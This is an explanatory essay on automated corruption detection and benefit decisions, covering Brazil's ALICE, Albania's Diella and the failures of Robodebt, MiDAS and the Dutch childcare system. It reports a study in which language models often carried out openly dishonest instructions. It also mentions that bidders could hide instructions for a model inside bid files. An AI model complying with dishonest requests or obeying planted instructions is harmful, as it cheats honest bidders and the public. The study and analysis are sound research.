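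Even a correct total of ALICE's savings would measure something broader than corruption. The CGU attributes the savings to agencies revising the quantities they planned to buy. When an auditor steps in, the saving is the same whether an official ordered too many laptops by mistake or for a bribe.

### The Defence Ministry's 29 alerts

The CGU does not audit the Defence Ministry, which has its own internal control office. The office's *Relatório de Consultoria* (Ministério da Defesa, 2026) describes its work on ALICE and covers 127 reports received in 2025. Ninety-eight contained no alert. Of the other 29, the office upheld one, in December, and rejected 28, a precision of 3.4%.

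An annex, the *Matriz de Evidências*, quotes the clause behind each rejected alert and gives the reason for rejecting it. It has 30 entries, two more than the report's total. All are rejections, so the annex doesn't cover the alert that the office upheld.

| What the test looked for | Entries | Why the office rejected the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates of good practice for medicines | 17 | Supplier had to show the certificate only after contracting (16); no such clause in the tender (1) |
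| Proof of paid-up capital | 9 | Not a condition for qualifying as a bidder (8); no such clause in the tender (1) |
| Local endorsement of an out-of-state professional registration | 2 | Not due until the contract stage |
| Tax clearance certificate | 1 | Due only after the evaluation of bids |
| Approval for a large IT purchase | 1 | Purchasing unit had already gone through the approval process |

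Most of these rejections depend on when the agency requires a document. An agency can restrict competition unfairly by requiring a document from every bidder, but it may be entitled to require the same document from the winner. ALICE found the right words in the tenders but apparently could not determine at which stage the requirement applied.

All 17 medicine alerts concerned the Armed Forces Hospital, which put almost the same clause in its tenders from January to December. The control office rejected each alert in almost the same words, and one tender came up in both September and October. A small change to the test could have prevented most of this work. The CGU has people who could make that change. Borges and colleagues describe a commission of procurement specialists who validate the tests, and regular reviews in which tests with poor results are switched off. Nothing in the ministry's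 report suggests that anyone told these specialists about the hospital's clause.

### Poor alerts or a lenient ministry?

The annex makes a good case that the alerts were poor. It quotes the tender documents closely enough for readers to check its reasoning, most of which is sound. Two of the clauses that ALICE supposedly found were not in the tenders.

Independent reviewers have also rejected most of the alerts they saw. In *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, Dantas and Martins (2022) looked at 17 alerts from 2021 about three state-owned technology and telecoms companies. CGU auditors, who don't work for those companies, upheld four, one of which was still under review, and rejected 13. This sample can't show how precise ALICE is in general, because Dantas and Martins chose companies whose data were easy to get and thought the tests needed adapting to the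 separate procurement law that governs state-owned companies.

The ministry's rate of 3.4% may not be much worse than 24%, because many of its 29 alerts were about the same few questions. Two kinds of clause account for 26 of the 30 entries. If each kind of alert counts once, the office faced about half a dozen questions and may have upheld one of them, which is not clearly different from four in 17.

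One reason to think the checking was lenient is that the control office belongs to the ministry whose purchases it reviewed. For 2025, the office also reclassified the checking of alerts from assessment, which is a form of audit, to advisory work. Under an earlier rule, the staff who received the alerts passed the high-value ones to the ministry's audit unit, but the Ministério da Defesa has ended that step. If the staff uphold an alert, they send the purchasing unit a notice of possible risks. The unit then decides what to do, and it may find advice both easier to accept and easier to ignore than an audit finding.

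A few of the rejections in the annex are weaker than the rest. In one, the tender required an out-of-state engineering firm to get its registration endorsed locally before contracting, but the reviewer wrote that this applied only after contracting. The alert may still have been wrong, since the rule might have applied only to the winning bidder. In both registration cases, the reviewer added that no bidder had been excluded because of the requirement. This is weak evidence that the requirement did no harm, because there would be no record of a company that read it and decided not to bid. The office rejected the IT alert based on a memo from the unit making the purchase.

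Poor alerts probably explain most of the 28 rejections. Leniency may explain a few, but nobody can say how many without a second opinion, which would take little work to get. A CGU auditor could read the 29 tenders without seeing the ministry's verdicts. The auditor could also read some of the 98 reports that raised no alert, because a lenient office and a weak test would both go unnoticed there.

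The Ministério da Defesa's report nonetheless concludes that the results confirm ALICE's effectiveness and that the tool substantially improves the ministry's ability to detect irregularities in time. It describes January and October as peaks because half of the reports in those months contained alerts. January had only two reports and one alert, and the office rejected that alert and all five of October's. The ministry seems to have judged the system by how often it raised alerts, which doesn't show whether the alerts were correct.

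A system with low precision can still be useful. Three of the alerts in Dantas and Martins's sample led to recorded savings of 18.4 million reais, enough to pay a federal auditor for about 60 years, and checking an alert generally took one official no more than seven working days. With savings that large and checks that short, an agency could reasonably accept three false alerts for each correct one, and might even accept 28 if the correct one were valuable enough. The Defence Ministry's report doesn't give a value for the alert it upheld, so we can't tell whether the year's checking was worth the effort.

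### Buyers, auditors and outsiders

The buyer's own staff are the best people to fix honest drafting mistakes, because they know why a clause is there and can change it before any company sees it. In 2025 the CGU finished building ALICE into the federal procurement portal, where purchasing officials can run it on their own documents. A false alert at this stage wastes a few minutes.

A corrupt official who wants to steer a contract to a friend could also use the alerts, rewording the tender until they disappear. Dantas and Martins did not describe individual tests in their study because the details would help people evade them. One solution would be to give buyers the tests for common drafting errors and reserve for auditors those that look at prices, suppliers and patterns across many tenders. Alerts from the reserved tests should go to someone outside the purchasing office, without advance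 notice to the buyer.

Ukraine has given part of this job to people outside government. Dozorro, a monitoring platform run by the campaign group Transparency International Ukraine, lets civic groups examine public tenders and report suspicious ones. It has used machine learning trained on experts' judgements to help pick out such tenders. These reviewers have no reason to protect the ministry that is buying, but they can't suspend a tender or demand internal papers, so they depend on an authority to act on what they find. The Brazilian ministry's control office has good access but little independence. An arrangement that combined access with independence would let outsiders see which alerts officials had rejected, and why, once publication could no longer harm an investigation.

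Someone also has to check the tests themselves. Brazil's federal audit court, which received a copy of ALICE from the CGU in 2016 and developed it separately, is piloting a version called ALICE 360 that looks for abnormal prices. Participating audit courts choose the categories of goods and the minimum values. The system compares prices overnight and lists the statistical method, the limits applied and the purchases used for comparison with each result. People must approve any change to the categories.

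The categories that the system uses to compare prices are a good place for human approval. A price is only high or low compared with the prices of similar things, so if the system puts hospital beds in the same category as ordinary ones, every hospital bed will look overpriced. A reviewer who checks a category once before it is used can prevent hundreds of false alerts. The reverse mistake is more worrying. If a category is too broad or already full of inflated prices, a corrupt price looks normal and reviewers get no alert.

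### Why an alert is a lead and not evidence

An earlier rule of the Ministério da Defesa defined an ALICE alert as a result that indicates a possibility. The alert is a reason to investigate, and the evidence is what the investigator then finds. For example, the alert about the hospital's clause was accurate in that the words were there, but someone had to read the rest of the document to see that their meaning was innocent.

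Other alerts have innocent explanations that do not appear in the tender documents. A high price may reflect delivery to a remote town. Two bidders may share an address because they rent space in the same building. Even a clause that does favour one company may have come from an old template. To prove corruption, an investigator usually has to show what people knew and what they gained. That evidence comes from messages, payments or witnesses, which an automated check of tender documents does not cover.

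Treating alerts as leads also helps investigators keep their methods secret. If an agency punishes a company because of an alert, the company can fairly ask how the test works and how often it is wrong. If the agency used the alert only as a reason to obtain bank records, the argument will be mainly about those records.

The investigator still needs a record of how the case began. It should include the tender as it stood on the day of the alert, since buyers amend documents, the version of the test that flagged the tender, and the database entries the system used. Those entries should be dated, because a supplier barred in June may have been eligible in March. The reviewer should write down what they checked, what evidence they found for and against the alert, and why they upheld or rejected it. This makes automation bias easier to spot, since a reviewer who merely agreed with the system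 will have little to write.

The Defence Ministry deserves some credit for explaining its rejections, since many agencies would have recorded only the word "rejected". Its annex identifies the tender, quotes the clause and gives a reason for almost every rejection, so readers can see that one reviewer confused "before" with "after".

### The corruption that raises no alert

It is harder to find the corrupt cases that the system misses than to check the cases it flags, and training it on past cases can make this worse. Suppose officials rigged 100 tenders, 60 by writing restrictive clauses and 40 through secret agreements between bidders. Auditors are used to looking for restrictive clauses, so they have caught 30 of the first group and only two of the second. The agency now trains a model on its records, in which 32 of these tenders count as corrupt and the other 68 as clean.

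The model learns to recognise restrictive clauses. It also learns that collusive tenders are usually fine, because the agency recorded 38 of the 40 as fine. Suppose it flags all 60 tenders with restrictive clauses and none of the others. Measured against the agency's records, it catches 30 of 32 known cases, or 94%, but it misses 40 of the 100 actual cases. If a better model flagged the collusive tenders as well, the agency would count 38 of those correct alerts as errors.

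Tests written by hand have a similar weakness. ALICE's tests came from a list of faults that auditors already knew how to find, and the developers' early trials measured how often an alert was right, but not how many rigged tenders raised no alert. When auditors first tested the tool, some complained that it would draw attention to certain tenders and away from others that might also have problems. The concern was reasonable, because if auditors mostly follow alerts, they will mostly confirm the kinds of corruption that the alerts describe, and those cases will shape the next set of tests.

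Searching for patterns across many tenders can break this circle. Brazil's competition authority does this with a system called Cérebro, which looks for signs of a cartel, such as companies taking turns to win. Dantas and Martins report that it led to an operation in 2018 against 13 companies, with signs of coordination in more than 4,700 tenders but evidence of collusion in only 50. Each tender might have looked normal by itself.

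Investigators can also look somewhere new. From 2016 to 2024, the CGU's special operations identified losses of 0.2 to 0.6 billion reais a year. In 2025 the figure reached 13.6 billion, after large operations in areas such as pensions and mining, where there had been none before. A few huge cases can distort such a series, but the low earlier figures did not mean that those sectors were clean. Tests of tender documents would not have found illegal deductions from people's pensions.

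Agencies can also apply new tests to old tenders. In 2026, Chinese authorities re-examined past tenders in Jiangshan and other places. Such a review has advantages over ALICE's eight-day check, because the investigator can see who bid, who won and how the price changed afterwards, and any newly discovered case can correct the records that train the next model. But by then the money is gone, documents may be missing, and practices that were normal at the time may look suspicious under newer rules. Officials accused on the basis of an old pattern should be able to see the original tender file and explain it.

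Missed material can harm the accused too. The UK's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, has faced questions about the software it uses to narrow huge collections of emails and files to those that investigators will read. Prosecutors in England and Wales have to disclose material that could reasonably help the defence, and they can't disclose an email that their search didn't return. Questions about the software are hard to answer if nobody examined what it left out, but they don't prove that it missed anything or that any conviction was wrong.

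To check the software, investigators can read a random sample of the documents it set aside, but as with unflagged benefit claims, a sample can easily miss what is rare. They should therefore also let the defence propose its own searches, since the defendant may know which email to look for.

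## Does taking officials out of contract decisions reduce corruption?

Taking officials out of contract decisions would probably reduce bribes from companies to the people who score their bids. It would do much less about rigged criteria, false records or threats against rival bidders. Albania promised to do this in September 2025, when its prime minister named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. More than a year later there is no sign that Diella decides any tenders, so we can't use it to judge whether removing officials works. The criminal investigation of the agency that built Diella is more informative, because it suggests which kinds of corruption would continue even if the scorer couldn't be bribed.

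### The case for removal

A company that wants to win a contract through bribery needs an official who can deliver it. In the 1980s, the economist Robert Klitgaard summed up the conditions for corruption as monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. Software that scores bids by a published formula removes much of the discretion. The company then has no official at that stage to bribe, threaten or win over with a job for a relative, and the software applies the same rule to every bidder. An auditor can also rerun the calculation to check a score, which is not possible when the score rests on an evaluator's private impressions.

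Even simple software can reduce corruption by limiting officials' discretion. A procurement expert interviewed for *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) thought AI could limit outside influence on evaluations, partly by replacing verbal grades such as "sufficient" with numbers. An official who enters a delivery time has less room to favour a bidder in return for a bribe than one who chooses between "sufficient" and "not sufficient".

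Ordinary rules can also take away officials' discretion. Prime Minister Edi Rama says that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31% of Albania's procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. These are the government's own figures, but a fall that large would have removed many opportunities for bribery, and most of it must have happened before Diella existed.

### Where the discretion goes

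The main objection is that discretion moves to whoever sets the criteria and weights and controls the data and access rights. Suppose two firms bid for a contract. The software gives the cheaper bid 100 points for price and the other proportionally fewer, then combines the price and quality scores using weights that an official chose.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €1.00 million | €1.25 million |
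| Price score | 100 | 80 |
| Quality score | 70 | 95 |
| Total if price counts for 60% | **88** | 86 |
| Total if price counts for 50% | 85 | **87.5** |

Firm B wins whenever price counts for less than about 56% of the total score. An official who knows roughly what each firm charges can therefore pick the winner by setting the weight on price, months before anyone bids. Both weightings look reasonable, the software scores the two firms by the same rules, and an auditor who checked the scoring would find nothing wrong.

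People could also corrupt a tender through its data. Under Albania's plans, a virtual file on each company will draw on more than 40 public registers, so bidders will no longer have to collect certificates. This should save honest firms a lot of work, but it also means that someone who can alter a tax record could get a rival disqualified without interfering in the tender itself. Someone with early access to sealed bids could tell a favoured bidder what price to beat.

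Defenders of removing officials from contract decisions make a good point that the remaining choices, such as how to weight the criteria, are fewer and easier to see than hundreds of evaluators' judgements. An official's choice of weights is recorded, and anyone can ask for the reasons. But if many tenders use the same template, a bribe to the person who controls it buys more than a bribe to any single evaluator did. Moving discretion away from evaluators therefore reduces corruption only if someone outside the system monitors the people who now hold it.

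### What Albania announced and what Diella does

Rama announced the appointment on 11 September 2025. Diella would assess each bid independently and help make tenders "100% free of corruption", according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Until then Diella had been a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal.

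That is still Diella's main use. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, from November 2026, reports about 20,000 interactions a day on the portal and describes procurement as a new task. Two months earlier, the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that those in charge had only just finished drafting the technical specifications.

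On 17 November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. The text of his speech, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, describes plans for Diella to help with technical specifications, budget ceilings and the evaluation of bids. The agency's introduction says people will still make the decisions, which is a large retreat from the original promise. The system that eventually handles tenders may not be the current Diella. Brojka understood in May that the government would buy a different AI system for procurement, and Rama has since announced a second one, Gjoni.

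Little is known about how people will check any of these systems. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama now says, contrary to the first announcement, that anyone with concerns will be able to follow the process and check it manually. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI at several stages, but Brojka found no rules in the amendments on how to monitor the system or which institution is liable when it goes wrong. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office and the agency that built Diella supervise it, and that no parliamentary committee is responsible for it.

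The Constitutional Court has since set minimum conditions for using AI in government. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees that made the prime minister responsible for Diella, and the court rejected their request in October 2026, largely on procedural grounds. Two judges dissented. In its reasons, published in November, the court treated Diella as a tool with no legal personality, which cannot hold or transfer public powers. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists the conditions, which include human oversight, a clear legal basis and a way to suspend the system if its data are at risk of manipulation. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) explains that responsibility stays with the official who holds the legal power. This establishes who is accountable for a bad award, but not who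 will check a score, or when.

### The investigation of Diella's builders

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs Diella, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Special prosecutors accuse its former director and deputy director of taking part in a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders. The investigation covers 19 procedures with a combined budget of about €59 million, according to Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026).

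These are allegations, and prosecutors had charged the two officials and two technology company owners but had not indicted anyone by August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. A businessman whom prosecutors consider a key figure denies the charges through his lawyer. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País found no indication that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. Tirana Times warns of a satirical story about Diella that others passed off as news.

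The alleged methods matter more here than the link to Diella. Prosecutors suspect that officials used unlawful criteria to favour certain companies and that others in the group intimidated rival bidders into withdrawing appeals, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen tenders. A businesswoman who bid for government technology projects told prosecutors that some winners seemed to have been chosen in advance, and that companies then delivered something other than what their contracts specified. Noa.al's *AKSHI, dëshmia që trondit* (2026), which reports her testimony, notes that investigators are still verifying it.

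If these allegations are true, replacing the evaluators with software would have made some bribes pointless, but most of the alleged scheme could still have gone ahead, even if the software had scored every bid accurately. The software would have scored bids against the same unlawful criteria. The threats would still have worked, because they were aimed at bidders rather than evaluators. A scoring system also would not have checked what companies delivered after they won.

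### Corrupt uses of AI and how bidders adapt

A corrupt official can also misuse the AI system itself. *The Corruption Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for the campaign group Transparency International, defines corrupt uses of AI as the abuse of AI systems by people with entrusted power for private gain (Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill, 2022). Someone might design a system to be corrupt, exploit a weakness in one designed honestly, or use such a system for a corrupt purpose. In procurement, a developer could make the system give extra points to bids with a feature that only one firm offers, or the head of an agency could run fraud checks only on a friend's competitors.

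This definition requires intent and private gain, so it leaves out honest errors and accidental bias. It also means that an accuracy test is not enough to detect corruption. A system that cheats in one tender out of 200 and decides the rest correctly would score 99.5%. To catch the cheating, an auditor would have to check who benefits when the system decides wrongly.

Brojka warns that a model trained on corruptly awarded contracts will favour the same suppliers and make the result look legitimate, and recommends filtering out suspect tenders before training. Someone still has to decide which tenders are suspect. In Albania, AKSHI's 19 procedures are the obvious candidates, but no court has ruled on them. A corrupt official would also prefer to keep such contracts in the data as examples of good awards.

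Bidders who have no power over the system can still adapt to it. A tender with a single bid is a common warning sign. Rama cites a rate of 23% for Albania in 2025, against 32.3% in the European Union, as evidence that its procurement compares well. He may be right, but a firm that knows about this indicator can ask a friendly company to submit a second bid that is meant to lose, and the tender then counts as competitive. The businesswoman who testified also described an informal group of technology companies that coordinated their bids. If such groups exist, they would lower the single-bid rate while making competition worse.

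Similar tricks work against other indicators. Cartel members can use different addresses, vary their prices so their bids don't look copied, and take turns winning at irregular intervals. If a language model reads the bids, a firm could write its proposal to suit the model or hide instructions for the model in the file.

Indicators of corruption still help when bidders know about them, because evading them is expensive and risky. A company that helps a bidder do so will want a share of the profits, and its staff may later talk to prosecutors. An agency can keep its fraud tests secret, but it must disclose its criteria for awarding the contract so that honest bidders know what it wants. Dishonest bidders will therefore always know part of what the software measures.

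### What people ask machines to do

Removing officials also removes the ones who would have refused to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues examined this indirectly in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in September 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a machine to report them.

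The researchers varied how people gave the instructions. One group wrote explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a three. Another chose the machine's training data, and a third set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with roughly 75% of those who wrote rules and only 12–16% of those who used the dial. Participants who turned the dial towards profit could do so without explicitly telling the machine to lie. The pattern held whether people had to delegate or could choose to.

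In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers gave them to other people and to language models. Human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions about 25–40% of the time, depending on the task, even though refusing could cost them money. The models' rates were mostly 60–95%. Explicitly banning the specific kind of cheating made the models comply less often but usually didn't stop them completely. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

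The percentages from the die-roll game cannot be used to estimate how many officials would cheat. The participants were not procurement officials, the sums were tiny compared with a €3 million contract, nobody offered them a bribe and they did not risk prison. A clerk whose manager wants a tender rigged may also find it harder to refuse than a stranger in an online study, so the study may overstate how often human officials would refuse.

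The difference between the rules and the dial seems more likely to apply to officials, because they also have reasons to prefer wrongdoing they don't have to spell out. An official might hesitate to write "give this company ten extra points" but be comfortable telling a system to put more emphasis on local experience, knowing which company has it. This is a reason to make officials state award criteria as explicit rules, and to be wary of AI systems that accept broad goals and work out the scoring themselves.

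### Separate duties, a record of changes and a right to challenge

Different people should build the system, run the tenders and audit the results. AKSHI currently builds and runs Diella and supervises it jointly with the prime minister's office. Albania could leave the software to AKSHI, give the tenders to its new central purchasing body and appoint an auditor who answers to neither. Verfassungsblog recommends independent technical and legal audits with parliamentary oversight, which would help. But it also names AKSHI among the bodies that could carry out and evaluate pilot projects, and an agency shouldn't evaluate its own software, whether or not its former managers are guilty.

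Officials should fix the criteria and weights before bidding opens. The system should log who made every later change, when and why, including changes to the software and to the company records it uses. Developers who can edit the log could hide their own changes, so the auditor should hold a copy. The auditor can then rerun the evaluation to see whether small changes in the weights produce a different winner. Many honest tenders will be close, so a different winner does not by itself prove manipulation. If the same company keeps winning by a few points under unusual weights, someone should find out who chose those weights.

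Losing bidders should be able to see how the system scored them and challenge both the score and the criteria. They know the market and have a strong reason to read the file closely. Rama expects that losers will want to check every page at first, and that people will later accept that the winners deserved to win. Bidders should keep the right to check even then, because officials can change the criteria in any later tender.

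The AKSHI allegations suggest that this right also needs protection. Albania's 2024 amendments allow an automated complaints system to freeze and unfreeze tenders depending on the response to a complaint. If withdrawing a complaint automatically unfroze the tender, a criminal could restart it by frightening the bidder who complained, without bribing anyone. An official outside the buying agency should have to find out why the bidder withdrew the complaint, and should be able to pursue it without the bidder.

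## Where were the officials when automated benefit decisions went wrong?

Officials took part in all three of the best-known failures, but few of them checked whether the person accused owed any money. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, senior officials went ahead with a method of calculating debts that government lawyers had questioned, and took caseworkers out of most of the process. In the US state of Michigan, officials let a computer system called MiDAS decide by itself that people had committed fraud. Dutch officials handled many childcare benefit cases themselves and treated thousands of parents as cheats.

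Only the Dutch authorities used AI in the usual sense, a model that learned from past cases which applications were likely to be wrong. Robodebt applied fixed rules written by people, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* explains, and MiDAS seems to have made its fraud decisions the same way. The lessons about oversight still apply to AI, because a fixed rule is easier to oversee than a learned model, since anyone can read it and try it on an example. If officials let a faulty calculation run for four years when they could have checked it by hand in two minutes, we can't assume they would do better with a model whose reasoning they can't read.

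### How Robodebt created debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government tried to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office only had totals employers reported for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had its system spread each total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compare the result with what the person had reported at the time.

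Suppose someone earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses their job, and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Earnings reported to the department | None needed | A$0 |

The system calculates that the person did not report A$500 of income in each of 13 fortnights. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the supposed overpayment is A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all. A 10% penalty brings the demand to A$2,860, although the person owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only when pay hardly varies, which is unlikely for people who claim benefits for part of a year.

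When the figures differed, the system sent a letter telling the person to confirm or correct the tax office's information online. If the person did not reply or could not produce enough evidence, the system used the average to raise a debt. The department could then deduct money from current benefits, take a tax refund or send debt collectors. The claimant in the example could get a debt even by truthfully confirming the A$13,000. According to an overview by the royal commission that investigated the scheme, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), people who confirmed their total had no warning of how the system would use it.

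This reversed the burden of proof. Before Robodebt, compliance officers picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, for periods up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people reply online.

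Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have predicted that most people would be given a debt without having responded. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### Who could have stopped Robodebt

The first people who could have stopped the system saw the legal problem before it was built. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, the minister, Scott Morrison, was advised in a briefing that the law would have to change. He asked officials to develop the proposal and consider the necessary legislation. By March, the paper for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said that no legislation was needed.

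The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared that paper. The royal commission had criticised Morrison for not asking why the legal problem had disappeared. *Operation Myrtleford* concluded that Morrison and three of the other five people investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

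In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By January the media were full of stories about wrong debts, including an account of a young man's suicide. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* reports that Professor Whiteford, who warned about averaging in 2017, thought at the time that the government couldn't possibly have done that.

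The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, was looking into the scheme by then. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled this investigation too. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. The Ombudsman did not question whether averaging was lawful, but ministers then cited the report as proof that it was.

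Appeals produced the right answer. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, according to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021). The department corrected the individual cases and otherwise ignored the decisions. It never appealed, though it could have done so and got a ruling that settled the matter. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn that similar challenges had succeeded.

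In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had it finalised. The government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, about five years after the first warning. It stopped after the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion as the law firm.

By then the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to refund the money, cancelled the debts and paid a further A$112 million under a settlement that Murphy approved in 2021. Murphy saw little evidence at the time that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely. The royal commission later brought to light thousands of documents, many of them new to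 the claimants' lawyers, and these led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Beach (2026), the judge who approved it in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, expected the last individually assessed claims to be paid by July 2028.

The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include about A$1 billion in cancelled debts that nobody had paid. Refunds and settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, not counting the cost of running and undoing the scheme.

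### MiDAS and the meaning of fraud

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could issue a fraud finding against an unemployed person without any employee reviewing the case. It compared claims with employers' records. Claimants in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v SAS Analytics*, alleged that it spread quarterly wages evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual wages. They also alleged that it sent suspects a questionnaire and could find fraud if they didn't reply within ten days.

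Government Technology reports that Michigan charged penalties of up to four times the overpayment and took money from wages and tax refunds. A US$1,000 overpayment caused by an honest mistake could therefore become a debt of US$5,000. Mismatched records may show that someone was overpaid, but they rarely show intent to cheat.

Michigan eventually re-examined 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, and it reversed about 70% of them. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), most of the people in the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. In others, the person had earned the wages in different weeks from those they claimed benefits for. News reports often describe everyone in these cases as innocent, which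 is fair with respect to fraud but not always to the overpayment.

Grant Bauserman's objection was correct but took months to succeed. In December 2014 the agency told Bauserman to pay US$19,910. Bauserman protested on time through the agency's website, and the agency forwarded the protest for a hearing, but the hearings office sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took Bauserman's tax refund. It later read the evidence and declared its own decision void on 30 September, almost ten months after the demand.

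The agency's officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before they stopped the automatic decisions, according to records that Government Technology describes. They also had less reason to look for errors than a private firm might, since the agency kept the penalties. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from US$3.1 million to US$102.5 million in four years. That increase should have made someone ask whether fraud had really grown so much, though it doesn't prove that anyone pursued false cases for the money.

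The 62,784 cases involved 49,910 people. Michigan refunded US$20.8 million, and the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to settle the case for US$20 million later that year.

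### Three separate problems in the Netherlands

Tens of thousands of Dutch parents were falsely accused of fraud, and officials made many of the worst decisions without the algorithm that is often blamed. The algorithm played a part, but it did not decide how much parents had to repay.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. Without one, they could hardly check whether the score was wrong.

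The demands were so large because of how the authority and the courts read the law. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid all of their share, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers €8,000, and the parents can prove they paid €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. The authority would demand €8,000. If it had recalculated the benefit as 80% of the €9,500 in proven costs, the family would have owed €400.

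The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the harsh reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount, although parliament had not changed the law. Before then, a family that the authority had picked at random, without using a model, would have faced the same €8,000 demand.

Officials' own conduct was a third cause. A special anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and treated the parents who used them as suspects. In the 2014 CAF 11 case, the authority stopped payments to hundreds of families who used one agency before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. It also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans.

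An in-house lawyer advised in March 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation that August, in a report about 232 of the families. The authority acted on neither recommendation for years. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which criticised ministers, civil servants, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned a month later. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, so the minimum payments exceed €1.2 billion. It is unclear how many of these parents the risk model had selected.

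### Where oversight failed

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | None for debts that relied on averaging alone | Claimants alleged a breach of due process | Courts accepted full recovery until 2019 |
| Check before the demand | Mostly removed | None in 64% of the cases later reviewed | Officials checked, but often presumed guilt |
| Burden of proof | Recipient had to disprove the average | Claimants said silence could count as fraud | Parent had to prove every payment |
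| Appeals | Wins changed only individual cases | About 7% of fraud cases went to appeal | Courts backed the authority for years |
| Incentives | Government expected to save A$1.7 billion | Agency collected the penalties | Fraud work was meant to pay for itself |

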